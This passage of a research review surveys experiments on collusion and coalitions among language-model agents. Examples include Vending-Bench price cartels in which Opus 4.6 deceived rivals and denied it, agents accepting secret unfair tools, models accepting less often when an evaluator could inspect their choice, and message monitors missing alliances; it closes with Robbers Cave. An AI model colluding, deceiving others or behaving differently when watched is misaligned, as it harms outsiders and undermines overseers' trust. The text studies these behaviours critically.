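The best-known price agreement between language-model agents comes from *Vending-Bench 2*, another Andon Labs simulation. According to Inc., an agent starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers, choosing stock and setting prices. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,017 on average, compared with $5,478 for the previous best model. In a competitive version called the Arena, several agents run machines at the same location.

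Andon Labs reported "price collusion" by Opus 4.6 in the Arena, along with deception of other players. The agent wrote to a rival proposing prices of $2.50 and $3.00, and according to Claude World's *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026), it recruited all three competitors. The price of bottled water rose to $3, and Futurism quotes the agent as saying, "My pricing coordination worked!" Opus 4.6 still competed outside the agreement, directing rivals to expensive suppliers and later denying it. Radio Royal reported that when a rival ran short of Kit Kats, Opus 4.6 raised the price of its own by 75%.

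The prompt told the agent to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance after one year. This made money the only goal and came close to permitting any means of getting it. *Claude Opus 4.6 Escalates Things Quickly*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces a statement in which Andon Labs called the model "incredibly motivated to win" when put in such a game. The case shows that an agent with this instruction can think of a cartel, find members and get them to raise their prices, but not that the same agent would do so if a shop owner asked it to run a profitable business within the law. The record balance of $8,017 does not measure what a cartel is worth, since Opus 4.6 earned it in the version without rivals.

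A later Arena prompt, used for Claude Mythos Preview, changed the incentives by threatening to shut down all but the most profitable agents. *Andon Labs*, a web page that summarises the company's tests of Claude models, quotes the prompt. If survival depends on rank, a price increase that benefits every seller equally does not improve any seller's chance of surviving. An agent then has more reason to propose a cartel and then break it than to keep to it.

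Newer models still make such agreements. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than earlier models. In June, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the deceptive and power-seeking behaviour of earlier models. In the July simulation, the agents emailed each other under pseudonyms, and GPT-5.6 Sol undercut its own price floor. Sol did not win the competition; Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

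### An offer that needs two acceptances

In the auctions and in the Arena, the agents already had a way to send messages. Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would accept one if it was secret and gave them an advantage over the others. They used *Cleanup* and *Liar's Bar*, both with four players, and a procedure in which two agents must consent:

1. The program offers a secret tool to one agent, which accepts or refuses.
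2. If the agent accepts, it names another player as its partner.
3. The program sends that player an invitation, which it can also accept or refuse.
4. The tool starts working only if both have accepted. The other players are not told.

The two tools were a private message channel and a secret hint, which gave both partners advice written by the experimenters. The standard version of the offer described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Refusing carried no penalty.

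Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools in at least 98% of cases. The four smallest, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, accepted all 500 offers of each tool. The other two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every time.

Acceptance did not always lead to an alliance. GPT-4.1 accepted every offer of the channel, but only 30% of these offers led to a working channel, and the figure for the hint was 3%. It had chosen Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner for the hint in 97% of cases, and Claude refused every invitation. DeepSeek-R1 similarly chose Claude for 95% of its hints, and only 5% of its hints became active. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred GPT-4.1, which accepted, so almost all of its alliances formed. A single model that refuses can therefore block many alliances, but only if other agents keep choosing it. The players had first names such as Mike and Quinn, and the percentages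 alone do not establish whether an agent was drawn to a name or to the model behind it.

### How the wording changes the answer

Zeng and Rudzicz then offered the same tools in five other wordings. The table shows how often, in per cent, four of the models accepted the channel (before the slash) and the hint (after it).

| Wording of the offer | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-72B | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LLaMA-3-8B |
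|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openly unfair | 100 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Neutral: private and exclusive, no mention of unfairness | 100 / 100 | 58 / 90 | 100 / 49 | 100 / 100 |
| No mention that the game's designer provides the tool | 52 / 100 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Advantage no longer described as unfair | 100 / 100 | 0 / 86 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 100 |
| Ethical concerns added | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 95 / 100 |
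| Ethical concerns and possible penalties added | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 51 / 65 |

The two models that had always refused the tools accepted them in about half of cases or more when the wording was neutral, even though the tools gave them the same advantage over the same players. Anyone who wanted agents to collude would have no reason to call the tools unfair, so the neutral offer is the more realistic test. Conversely, a mention of ethical concerns made GPT-4.1 refuse everything it had accepted before.

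The wording of the offer also affected four models from 2026. All four always accepted the channel when the offer in *Liar's Bar* was neutral. When it was openly unfair, Claude Opus 5 still always accepted the channel, GPT-5.5 accepted it in 10% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6% and Claude Sonnet 5 never. The order was quite different for the unfair hint, which Sol accepted in 68% of cases and Opus 5 never accepted.

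The experimenters also added a sentence about an outside evaluator to the prompt. Sol's acceptance of the unfair hint fell to 36% when the evaluator could inspect the decision and stayed at 68% when it could not. Sonnet 5 refused even neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see its decision. When the evaluator could inspect the decision, Opus 5 accepted the unfair channel in 20% of cases on average. It always accepted with one of the five prompt versions and never with the other four, so a test using a single version would have given a rate of either 0% or 100%.

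### Compliance or a tendency to collude

One objection is that accepting such a tool is just compliance. The game's designer makes the rules and also offers the tool, and a player who is dealt a special card normally uses it. In *Liar's Bar*, even deceiving the other players is part of the game. Zeng and Rudzicz treat refusal as the desired response throughout, but a person who accepted the offer in a game among friends would hardly be accused of collusion.

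Several results support the objection. The small models accepted everything, including two tools that were open to all players on equal terms, so their answers can't be used to judge how they treat secrecy or unfairness. When the offer no longer mentioned the designer, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the channel fell from 100% to 52%, and Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 100% to 0%. These two agents seem to have taken the designer's offer as permission. The refusals after an ethical warning also fit the objection, since a warning indicates which answer the experimenter expects.

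Of the two models that refused the unfair tools, Qwen2.5-72B accepted the fair ones every time, as an agent that cares about fairness would. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often cited fairness when refusing the unfair tools, but it refused the fair ones as well, so its refusals must have had another cause.

With neutral wording, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted ordinary analysis and guidance tools in at most 37% of cases, compared with 49% to 100% for secret ones. A tendency to accept whatever the program offered therefore does not fully explain why they accepted the secret tools.

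The assigned goal also affected some models' choices. Zeng and Rudzicz removed the instruction to maximise survival and points but kept the rules and the scoring. GPT-4.1 then accepted the unfair hint in 14% of cases, down from 100%, and DeepSeek-R1 accepted it in 24%. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance of the channel fell to 68%, while GPT-4.1 still accepted it every time. The eight open-weight models in the main experiment did not change their answers, and Gemini's acceptance rates changed by at most two percentage points. GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 had therefore accepted the unfair hint largely as a means to the goal they had been given. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged in its explanations that the tool was unfair but accepted it for the strategic benefit.

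The experiment shows that many agents do not object to an unfair advantage when someone in charge offers it, but not that they look for one. The finding matters because a firm or an attacker could make such an offer. To test whether agents seek unfair advantages, an experimenter could give them the means to set up a private channel themselves and see which ones do. The experimenter could also offer a secret tool that harms the other players without helping its owner. An agent that merely complies would accept the tool, while one that pursues its own advantage would have no reason to.

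### What the allies did with their tools

Zeng and Rudzicz ran the games with four of the small models. In *Liar's Bar*, a player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they all match the target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim. Whoever loses the challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver, which eliminates the player with probability 1/6 on the first pull and with certainty by the sixth.

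The allies used the channel to collude. They shared private cards in about 80% of the 1,869 messages, promised not to challenge each other in 74% and selected a target in 74%. They challenged 97.6% of claims without the channel but only 30.7% with it. They bluffed only slightly more often with the channel (51% instead of 44%). Their scores tripled, as the payoff test in the first section showed, but the outsiders lost less than one point per game.

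The scoring rules may explain why the gain was so much larger than the loss. An agent receives 2 points for exposing a bluff and 2 for letting an honest claim pass, and loses 1 if it challenges an honest claim and survives. If the other players bluff 44% of the time, as the future allies did, challenging every claim earns an average of 0.44 × 2 − 0.56 × 1 = 0.32 points per claim, even before accounting for the risk of elimination, while challenging none earns 0.56 × 2 = 1.12. Before they had a channel, the agents were challenging far too often, and each could have improved its score by stopping, without any help from the others. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better play that the channel happened to encourage.

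The promises cannot explain the whole change in behaviour either. While three or four players remain, at least one ally sits directly after an outsider and can challenge only outsiders. If the allies had spared only each other, their challenge rate should have fallen to about half while an outsider was still in the game. A fall to 31% suggests that they also challenged outsiders less often, unless many of the claims came after both outsiders had been eliminated.

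The evidence of harm is clearer in *Cleanup*. Once either tool was active, the outsiders almost stopped cleaning the river and freezing other players, and their total scores barely rose after that, while the allies kept collecting apples. Nothing similar happened in the runs without a tool. Zeng and Rudzicz also calculated an index of equality, which is 1 when all four players earn the same. In *Cleanup*, it was 0.94 without a tool, 0.79 with the hint and 0.67 with the channel. In *Liar's Bar*, the corresponding values were 0.74, 0.69 and 0.60.

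The channel is more informative than the hint in both respects. In the hints for *Liar's Bar*, the experimenters told partners not to challenge each other, even when they suspected a bluff, and to challenge the other players. Agents that did so were following the experimenters' plan, whereas agents given the channel had to come up with the plan themselves.

### Regret against the cooperative optimum

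Researchers can more easily measure whether agents carry out their plans when the agents share a task with a known best solution. *Colosseum* uses three such tasks: assigning software tickets, scheduling meetings and transferring patients between hospitals. Each agent controls some of the decisions, and all agents should maximise a joint reward, which is the sum of their individual rewards. Overall regret is the difference between the best possible joint reward and the one they achieve.

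To see who loses out, *Colosseum* also calculates each agent's individual regret, which is how much more the agent could have earned by changing only its own decision. The coalition advantage is the average individual regret of the outsiders minus that of the coalition's members.

Suppose four agents each choose one of four tasks. Two tasks are worth 6 points and two are worth 2, but if two agents choose the same task, neither gets any points for it. The best joint reward is 16. A and B secretly agree to take one large task each. If C and D both choose the same small task, the joint reward is only 12 and the overall regret is 4. C or D could have earned 2 more points by switching to the unchosen task, while A and B could not have done better, so the coalition advantage is 2. If C and D instead take one small task each, both measures are 0, even though A and B still get three quarters of the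 points. The measures can detect an alliance that lowers the joint reward or leads outsiders to make choices they could have improved on, but they can miss one that takes the best tasks without doing either.

The evidence for collusion is much stronger when the prompt asks for it. In the main experiment, two agents received a private channel in addition to the public one, with no instruction to favour themselves. The coalition advantage rose in 11 of 19 models compared with runs without the channel. If the channel had no effect, so that a rise was as likely as a fall, 11 or more models would show a rise about a third of the time. When the prompt told the two agents to maximise their joint reward, the advantage rose in 15 models, a result that would occur by chance only about 1% of the time.

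Even a real increase without such an instruction might not come from collusion. In one private message that *Colosseum* reproduces, an agent claims a task that suits its skills and suggests that its partner take a different one to avoid duplicates. Two agents with an extra channel can divide their work better than the others, whether or not the channel is secret. *Colosseum* acknowledges that its experiment cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of extra communication. Giving the two agents a second channel that everyone could read but only they could write in would help to separate these effects.

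### Plans that the agents did not carry out

*Colosseum* also had GPT-5.4 rate how collusive the messages were, on a scale from 0 to 5. The rating rose by at least one point in 15 of the 19 models with the instruction to maximise their joint reward, but in only two without it. Models whose messages looked more collusive did not gain a larger advantage. The correlation between collusiveness and advantage was −0.14 with the instruction and −0.24 without it, and with 19 models neither value is distinguishable from zero. A monitor that reads only the messages would therefore flag some alliances that achieve nothing and miss others that benefit their members.

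One reason for the gap between plans and actions is that allies may not control anything useful. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, and their members' regret was between 0.02 and 0.08 on a normalised scale. Coalitions of ordinary departments made fewer decisions, and when they tried to favour themselves without lowering the joint reward, their regret was between 0.20 and 0.32.

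Allies can also get in each other's way. In the ticket task, the experimenters had colluding agents try to influence the others, for example by claiming authority or offering to trade favours. At least one such tactic reduced the allies' regret in nearly every setting. In the worst cases, however, these two tactics raised it to more than two and a half times its previous level, because the allies all went for the ticket that was best for them and collided.

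## How three or more agents choose partners and split gains

An alliance of two can fail because the allies get in each other's way, as in the ticket task, or because a third agent makes one of them a better offer. The experiments on secret alliances hardly tested the second cause. In *Colosseum*, the experimenters chose the coalition's members. Zeng and Rudzicz let an agent name its partner for a secret tool, but the players left out had no chance to bid for a partner.

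### Twelve units that any two of three agents can take

Suppose agents A, B and C divide 12 units by majority vote, so any two of them can take everything. A and B first agree to take 6 each. C then offers B 7 units and keeps 5. This would leave A with nothing, so A offers C 6 units.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B agree | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| C makes B a better offer | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| A makes C a better offer | 6 | 0 | 6 |

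After two rounds of offers, B is in the position C started from and has the same reason to make an offer. The bidding can go on forever because some pair can always gain by overturning the current split. A pair has a reason to do so whenever its two members get less than 12 between them. For no pair to have a reason, the three pairs' totals would have to add up to at least 36. But each agent belongs to two pairs, so the totals add up to twice 12, or 24. Under an equal split of 4 each, for example, any pair could exclude the third agent and gain 2 units per member.

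A split belongs to what game theorists call the *core* if no group of agents could all do better by acting without the rest. The core of the majority game is empty. If all three agents together could take 18 units while a pair could still take only 12, the core would contain one split, 6 units each. Three agents therefore have a stable reason to stay together only if the third adds at least as much to the total as it receives.

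Real bidding can end even when the core is empty. If A may make a single offer and the vote on it is final, A can offer B 1 unit and keep 11, because B gets nothing if it refuses. If bidding continues and C offers B 7 units, B may foresee that A will then tempt C away, and prefer to stay with A at 6. An agent that demands more than 6 is also easy to replace, because its partner then gets less than 6 and the outsider can offer that partner an equal split. Two partners taking 6 each is therefore a plausible result, but we can't predict which two. An experiment on coalitions has to specify who may make offers, how often, and whether an accepted offer is binding, since these rules can affect the result as much as the agents' inclinations do.

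### Groups that nobody wants to leave

Sometimes agents can choose their partners but cannot bargain over shares. Game theorists model this as a *hedonic game*, in which each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. The outcome is a partition, which assigns every agent to exactly one group. A partition can be stable in several ways.

If the members of a winning group in the majority game must instead share the 12 units equally, an agent gets 6 in a pair, 4 in a group of three and nothing alone. A partition is *Nash-stable* if no agent would rather move, on its own, to another group or to a group of one. The group of three is Nash-stable because an agent that left would get nothing. A pair with one outsider is not, because the outsider would like to join, and Nash stability ignores whether the pair would let it in. A partition is *core-stable* if no set of agents could leave together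 and all be better off. The group of three is not core-stable, because two members could leave together and raise their shares from 4 to 6. The pair with one outsider is core-stable, because each member of the pair already gets 6 and could not get more by joining the outsider. Nash stability is therefore a poor test for a coalition that keeps others out, since an outsider's wish to join is enough to make the partition count as unstable.

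*Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses hedonic games to study how language models sort themselves into teams. In its LLM Coalition Formation Game, each agent has separate scores between 0 and 1 for mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. A group's value is the average of the highest scores among its members in the three skills, minus a coordination penalty of 0.15k^1.3, where k is the number of agents in the group. Members share this value equally. Guo and colleagues assume that an agent reliably prefers the group that gives it a larger share only when the two shares differ by more than a margin ε. Otherwise, it may choose either group.

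There were six agents, two each on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B. In each episode, they received a question and could change groups, one agent per round, until no agent chose to move or 30 rounds had passed. The researchers compared six ways of forming groups and ran 400 episodes for each. "Consistency" in the table is how often an agent gave the same preference when asked again, and "accuracy" is how often the groups answered the question correctly.

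| How the groups formed | Stable partitions | Consistency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – | 0.58 |
| Each agent joins the group with the highest share | 52.1% | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Agents state a preference directly | 41.8% | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Agents reason step by step first | 58.4% | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Majority of several chains of reasoning | 62.7% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Coalition-of-Thought prompt | 73.2% | 0.86 | 0.81 |

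The last row shows the researchers' own protocol. Its prompt has the agent consider the members' skills, how well these complement each other, the group's likely performance and the overhead of coordinating before it states which group it prefers. Leaving out the step on complementary skills lowered stability the most, by 7.8 percentage points. Stability also fell as the number of agents grew, from 82.3% with four agents to 57.2% with ten.

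### Theorems about stability and what the experiment measured

Guo and colleagues prove that a Nash-stable partition exists, and that agents moving one at a time will reach one, but only under three strong assumptions. Every move that benefits the agent making it must also raise the total value of all groups, a more capable agent must never be worth less to a group than a less capable one, and ε must be smaller than half the smallest difference between an agent's possible shares. They put that smallest difference at about 0.08 and measured ε at 0.14 to 0.22, so the theorem does not cover the agents they tested. The smallest difference is in fact at most about 0.005, because the formula gives the stronger GPT-4 agent in mathematics 0.190 in a pair with one Claude agent and 0.185 in a pair with the other.

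A second theorem gives a minimum probability of stability for agents that make errors, assuming that their decisions are independent. With the measured consistency and a factor estimated from the same episodes, the minimum is 35%. The observed 73.2% is compatible with this, as any figure above 35% would be.

The 73.2% stability figure comes from asking each agent whether it would rather be in another group, not from calculating whether it would be better off there. Calculating this with the formula gives a very different result. Each of the six agents gets at least 0.51 alone, but at most 0.19 in a pair and 0.05 in a group of three, so the only Nash-stable partition is the one in which every agent works alone. The agents ended up in 2.8 groups on average, so at most 36% of episodes can have ended in that partition, about half the share that counted as stable.

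One episode that Guo and colleagues present as a success illustrates the problem. A GPT-4 agent gave up working alone to join two others because its skill in mathematics complemented their factual knowledge. Its share under the formula fell from 0.57 to 0.04. The choice may still have been sensible, since groups that answer by majority vote can be more accurate than one model, and the formula may penalize coordination too heavily. If so, the experiment is evidence that a structured prompt makes agents' stated preferences more consistent, but not that it helps them find stable coalitions.

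These coalitions answer questions, and one coalition's success does not harm the others. A hedonic game rules out such harm by definition, because an agent's payoff depends only on its own group. By contrast, a seller outside a cartel or a player outside an alliance has good reason to care what the members have agreed.

### Two votes against one

*Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026) comes closer to the majority game. Three representatives, all played by GPT-4.1, each tried to get the best payoff for their own group. One made an opening offer, the other two answered with counteroffers, and the first then put one plan to a final vote. If the plan failed, every group received a fallback payoff. In 12 of the games, the groups' interests conflicted and only one of the eight available plans would have left all three better off than the fallback. Ali ran each of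 these games twice under majority rule and twice under unanimity.

Under majority rule, 15 of 24 final offers passed, each by two votes to one, and each left one group worse off than the fallback. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both benefited everyone. So language models do exclude a third party when two votes are enough, at least when most of the available plans have a loser. However, the losing representative could not reply with a better offer to one of the winners, and each plan's payoffs were fixed, so the experiment cannot show how two allies would divide a gain or whether their alliance would survive a counter-offer.

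In Ali's later games, which Qwen3-Next-80B played under unanimity, proposers made a mistake in choosing partners. In one game, the fallback gave the proposer 41 points and the other two representatives 42 each. The second representative asked for a plan that would give the proposer 51 points, itself 58 and the third representative 60. The proposer instead offered a plan with 77, 33 and 71 points respectively, which favored itself and the third representative. The second representative vetoed it, and the proposer got 41 points, although another available plan would have given it 57 and both others more than the fallback.

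In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone, but the proposer got such a plan passed in only six. A proposer that picked one of the four plans at random would have offered such a plan half the time. The proposers kept offering deals that only two parties could want, even though they had just been reminded that they needed three yes votes. When the prompt also stated how many groups each plan would benefit, agreements rose from six to 31. The voters made no such mistakes, since they only had to compare two of their own payoffs. The model failed at working out what others would accept, which an agent must do to build a coalition.

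### Pledges and betrayals in elimination games

In an elimination game, players vote each other out, so they need allies to survive but can't all win. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten language models in two such games, *Survivor* and *Dead Last*. Six players talk in public and vote someone out, repeating this until three remain. The researchers searched 240 games for two kinds of statement: a declaration of alliance with a named player, and a call for everyone to vote against a named player. They then checked whether the speaker's next vote was consistent with the statement. The table shows five of the models, with the number of statements checked in brackets.

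| | Spared the declared ally | Voted as it had called for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 98% (322) | 92% (319) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92% (75) | 89% (257) |
| GPT-4o | 83% (23) | 86% (93) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 83% (46) | 62% (175) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 79% (34) | 59% (137) |
| Random votes | 73% | 25% |

Sparing an ally is weak evidence of coordination, because a player with several possible targets will usually spare any particular one by chance. GPT-5-mini's 98% is clearly above chance, but the figures for the last three models are not, given how few cases there were. Calls for a joint vote are better evidence. After such a call, 65% of the other players' votes went to the named player, compared with 24% by chance. Weaker models that broke their own call voted for players nobody had named. Stronger models usually did so to join another player's call after theirs had lost support, so some broken calls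 were attempts to stay in the majority rather than betrayals.

The check covers only the next vote, so the figures do not measure how long alliances last. A player that stays loyal for two rounds and turns on its ally in the third passes the check twice before failing it.

When only three players remain in *Dead Last*, they can divide 100 points if all three propose the same division. Each finalist has a veto, so two of them cannot exclude the third, as they could in the majority game. The finalists agreed in 40% of games. In games without any discussion they agreed in only 2%, possibly because 100 is not divisible by three, so even agents that all want equal shares can propose different numbers. Agents with a strong common interest in a deal therefore often failed to reach one, even when they could talk. The agreement rate does not show whether the shares were equal.

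*Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) studies a game with only one winner, so agents cannot share the gains. Seven agents with anonymous names hold private conversations and vote one player out in each of five rounds. The five eliminated players then choose the winner from the two finalists. An alliance can at best take two members to the final, where they have to compete with each other. Betraying an ally before then is risky, because an eliminated ally votes on the winner. In 999 games with 49 models, GPT-5.5 won 68 of the 152 games it played (45%), about three times the rate expected by chance. Those wins could have come from keeping its promises or from breaking them at the right moment. Murphy has published logs of the private conversations and votes, so researchers could trace each alliance from its first proposal to its end.

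Players may vote together without having agreed to, so shared votes alone are not enough to identify a coalition. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) found voting blocs that followed the model-family labels agents could see, in a removal game where no agent had anything to gain or lose individually. The final votes in *Agent Island* also favoured finalists from the voter's own provider, by 8.3 percentage points.

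### Broken promises in Diplomacy

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. They negotiate alliances, then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at once. Two armies of equal strength block each other, so a player usually needs a neighbour's support to advance, but nothing compels the neighbour to give it.

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) measured how reliably language models keep their promises in the game Diplomacy. A judge identified the promises made by the model playing France in eight games and compared them with its later orders. Models most often broke promises to support another player or join an attack. Kimi-K2 had the highest rate of broken promises and Gemini 2.5 Flash the lowest, but the rate had no clear relationship to model size.

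These rates partly depend on what the models promised. Kimi-K2 promised to take part in attacks twice as often as the others, while Gemini 2.5 and Qwen3 favoured promises of neutrality. A player can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but to keep a promise of support it must give the right order in the right season. The study also counted a failure to act as a broken promise, so a model that forgot an order or misread the map could appear to have betrayed its partner. To tell betrayal from incompetence, one could check whether the broken promises benefited the model that broke them. The rates also do not measure how long alliances last, since two partners may exchange a dozen promises and break only the last.

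The four-player game *So Long Sucker*, designed by Hausner, Nash, Shapley and Shubik, would be a harsher test because players have to form alliances and eventually betray them. *Reinforcing Competitive Multi-Agents for Playing 'So Long Sucker'* (2024) trained reinforcement learners to play it, but they started with no knowledge of the game. Their results cannot show how language models, which were trained on a great deal of text about loyalty and betrayal, would treat an ally.

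### Groups that form in conversation

Agents may also form groups without a vote or pledge. In the El Farol experiment mentioned earlier, Takata and colleagues (2025) let 20 agents talk to each other while they decided whether to go to the bar. The agents formed groups through these conversations and came to decide collectively, but they did not fully solve the crowding problem.

This is better evidence of social grouping than Mori and Johnson's statistical "tribes", but it is not evidence of coalitions. Friends who go to a bar together make it more crowded, but they do not necessarily keep anyone out or share a gain. Members of a coalition would take turns, as the two partners in the earlier example did, and leave outsiders worse off. Researchers could test whether talk leads to such arrangements by comparing the payoffs of group members and outsiders, then running the same games with the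 conversations blocked.

### Cheap partners and proportional shares

Research on people suggests two predictions to test on agents. In *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961), the sociologist William Gamson argued that people expect a share of the winnings proportional to the resources they contribute. They should therefore prefer the winning coalition with the fewest total resources, because their own contribution makes up more of it. For example, if A has 4 votes, B has 3 and C has 2, and 5 votes win 12 units, then B and C should join and split the units 7.2 to 4.8.

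| Coalition | Votes | Proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 7 | A 6.9, B 5.1 |
| A and C | 6 | A 8.0, C 4.0 |
| B and C | 5 | B 7.2, C 4.8 |

B and C each do best with the other, so A, who has the most votes, is left out. But the votes don't affect bargaining power, because any two players can win, as in the original majority game. A could offer C 6 units instead of 4.8, and C would have no reason to refuse except a belief that shares should follow votes. The best-known support for Gamson's idea comes from coalition governments, where parties tend to receive ministries roughly in proportion to the seats they contribute.

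Laboratory experiments on bargaining suggest instead that proposers tend to choose the partner who will accept the smaller offer. *Strategic Complexity Promotes Egalitarianism in Legislative Bargaining* (2025) describes two studies of three-player games in which the players had different fallbacks, the amounts they would receive if no deal was reached. Diermeier and Gailmard (2006) allowed a single round and found that proposers slightly favoured the partner with the lowest fallback. Miller, Montero and Vanberg (2018) let bargaining continue indefinitely and found that proposers tended to exclude the player with the highest fallback. A potential partner who can count on 1 unit without a deal will accept a smaller offer than one who can count on 4. As in Gamson's example, a player can therefore be excluded because of a strong position.

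Each of Ali's 15 majority deals had exactly two supporters, so they are consistent with smallest winning coalitions. But a proposer choosing at random would also have picked mostly plans with a loser, because only one plan in eight benefited everybody. The experiments with language models described here do not test proportional shares, because the plans in Ali's games had fixed payoffs, the finalists in *Dead Last* needed unanimity, and *Agent Island* has a single winner.

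There is no controlled evidence for the simplest case, in which three language models divide a sum by majority vote and can outbid each other. An experiment would be cheap to run. Researchers could have agents A, B and C divide 12 units, giving them equal votes in one version and 4, 3 and 2 votes in another, and record every offer until an agreed deadline. Everything else would stay the same. If the agents reason about power, both versions should produce the same mix of pairs and mostly equal splits. If they have adopted the human norm of proportional shares, B and C should ally more often in the second version, and B should get about 7 units when they do.

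## What research on human groups in conflict found

Gamson's theory predicts which players will join forces, but it does not explain why members of one group come to dislike another. The best-known explanation is realistic group conflict theory, which holds that hostility between groups arises from real competition over scarce resources or from incompatible goals. The American psychologist Donald Campbell named the theory in 1965, after the Turkish-born psychologist Muzafer Sherif had run its most famous experiment.

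According to Campbell, when two groups want something that only one of them can have, such as land, jobs or a prize, each group's success threatens the other. Members perceive this threat and become hostile to the other group. The threat also increases solidarity within their own group. They become more aware of belonging to it, draw its boundaries more sharply and treat defectors more harshly.

Hostility in this sense is more than competition, because a hostile group insults or damages the other even when it gains nothing. A seller that undercuts a rival only for profit is competing but not hostile, since it will leave the rival alone once there is nothing to gain.

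In *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, Sherif attributed hostility between groups to incompatible goals. Other theories trace prejudice to personal frustration or an authoritarian upbringing, but he argued that these at best explain why some members are more hostile than others, not why a whole group of ordinary people turns against another. He reasoned that changing the goals should reduce the hostility, and proposed "superordinate goals", which both groups strongly want and neither can reach alone.

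### The camp at Robbers Cave

In the summer of 1954, Sherif's team took 22 boys aged about eleven to a camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma. *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation* (Sherif, Harvey and colleagues, 1961) describes the experiment, which the team planned in three stages. They chose healthy, well-adjusted boys from similar Protestant, middle-class families who did not know each other, so that neither old quarrels nor differences in background could explain the results. The researchers posed as camp staff.

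In the first stage, two groups of eleven boys lived apart. The staff gave each group tasks that needed everybody's help, such as preparing a meal when the boys were hungry. Both groups developed leaders, rules and favourite places, and named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Two homesick Eagles left before the groups met.

The second stage was a tournament that included baseball, tug-of-war, tent pitching and a treasure hunt. Only the winners would receive a trophy, medals and pocket knives. At first the boys cheered the losing side after a game, but the groups soon began insulting each other. After losing a tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The Rattlers burned the Eagles' flag the next morning and raided their cabin that night. Burning a flag earned no points, so it is better evidence of hostility than playing hard in a game.

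Competition also affected how the boys judged each other. The staff had them pick up beans, then briefly projected an image that supposedly showed each boy's beans and asked them to estimate how many he had collected. The image always contained 35 beans, but the boys tended to give higher estimates for members of their own group.

Sherif and colleagues report that solidarity within the groups grew as hostility between them peaked. On a crowded public beach, for example, the boys kept almost entirely to their own group. Defeat could weaken solidarity, at least briefly. When the Rattlers lost a baseball game, they blamed each other, and one threatened to write home asking to leave. The quarrel ended when their leader turned it into a joke.

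### Contact and shared goals

In the third stage, the researchers first tested whether pleasant contact would reduce the hostility. They brought the groups together seven times in less than two days for meals, a film, firecrackers and other activities. The boys sat with their own group, traded insults and threw food at each other.

The researchers then created problems that required both groups to solve. They secretly shut off the camp's water supply, and the boys searched the pipeline and took turns clearing a blocked tap, but that evening the groups threw food at each other again. Later the groups pooled their money to hire a film. On a camping trip, they used the tug-of-war rope to pull a truck that supposedly would not start. By the end of the camp, the boys preferred to travel home together.

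Sherif and colleagues measured the boys' attitudes after the tournament and again at the end of the camp:

| | Rattlers after the tournament | Rattlers at the end | Eagles after the tournament | Eagles at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6.4% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 23.2% |
| Rejections that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47.1% |
| Unfavourable ratings of the other group | 53% | 4.5% | 76.9% | 22.6% |

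If the boys had ignored group membership, about 47% of the Rattlers' friendship choices and 58% of the Eagles' would have gone to the other group. The Rattlers' choices came fairly close to this, but the Eagles' did not.

The figures cannot separate the effect of shared goals from the effect of contact, because the researchers collected none between the contact phase and the shared-goals phase. Only observation supports the finding that contact failed, and contact had less time to work. Another pair of groups that kept meeting without shared goals would have been a fair comparison. The researchers also did not ask about friendships before the tournament, so the low figures after it may partly reflect that the boys had lived only with their own group.

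Other events may have helped reconcile the groups. The food fights stopped after the cook warned the boys that she could not make such good meals if she had to keep cleaning up. To avoid blame for the water shortage, the staff had mentioned that vandals sometimes tampered with the system, which may have given the groups a common enemy. Sherif had used a common enemy in 1949 but rejected the method in 1954 because it only widens the conflict.

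The reported changes are statistically significant, but the tests treated every choice and rating as a separate observation. The Rattlers' 99 friendship choices at the end of the camp, for example, came from eleven boys who influenced one another, and the whole camp provides only one case of groups in conflict.

### The staff as a third group

Sherif and colleagues intervened in the contest between the groups. They acknowledge that they adjusted the scores in staff-judged events to keep both groups hoping to win. They also fixed the treasure hunt, which decided the tournament, because they feared that the smaller Eagle group would fall apart if it lost. After the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag, the staff timed the next morning's breakfast so that the Rattlers would find the flag first.

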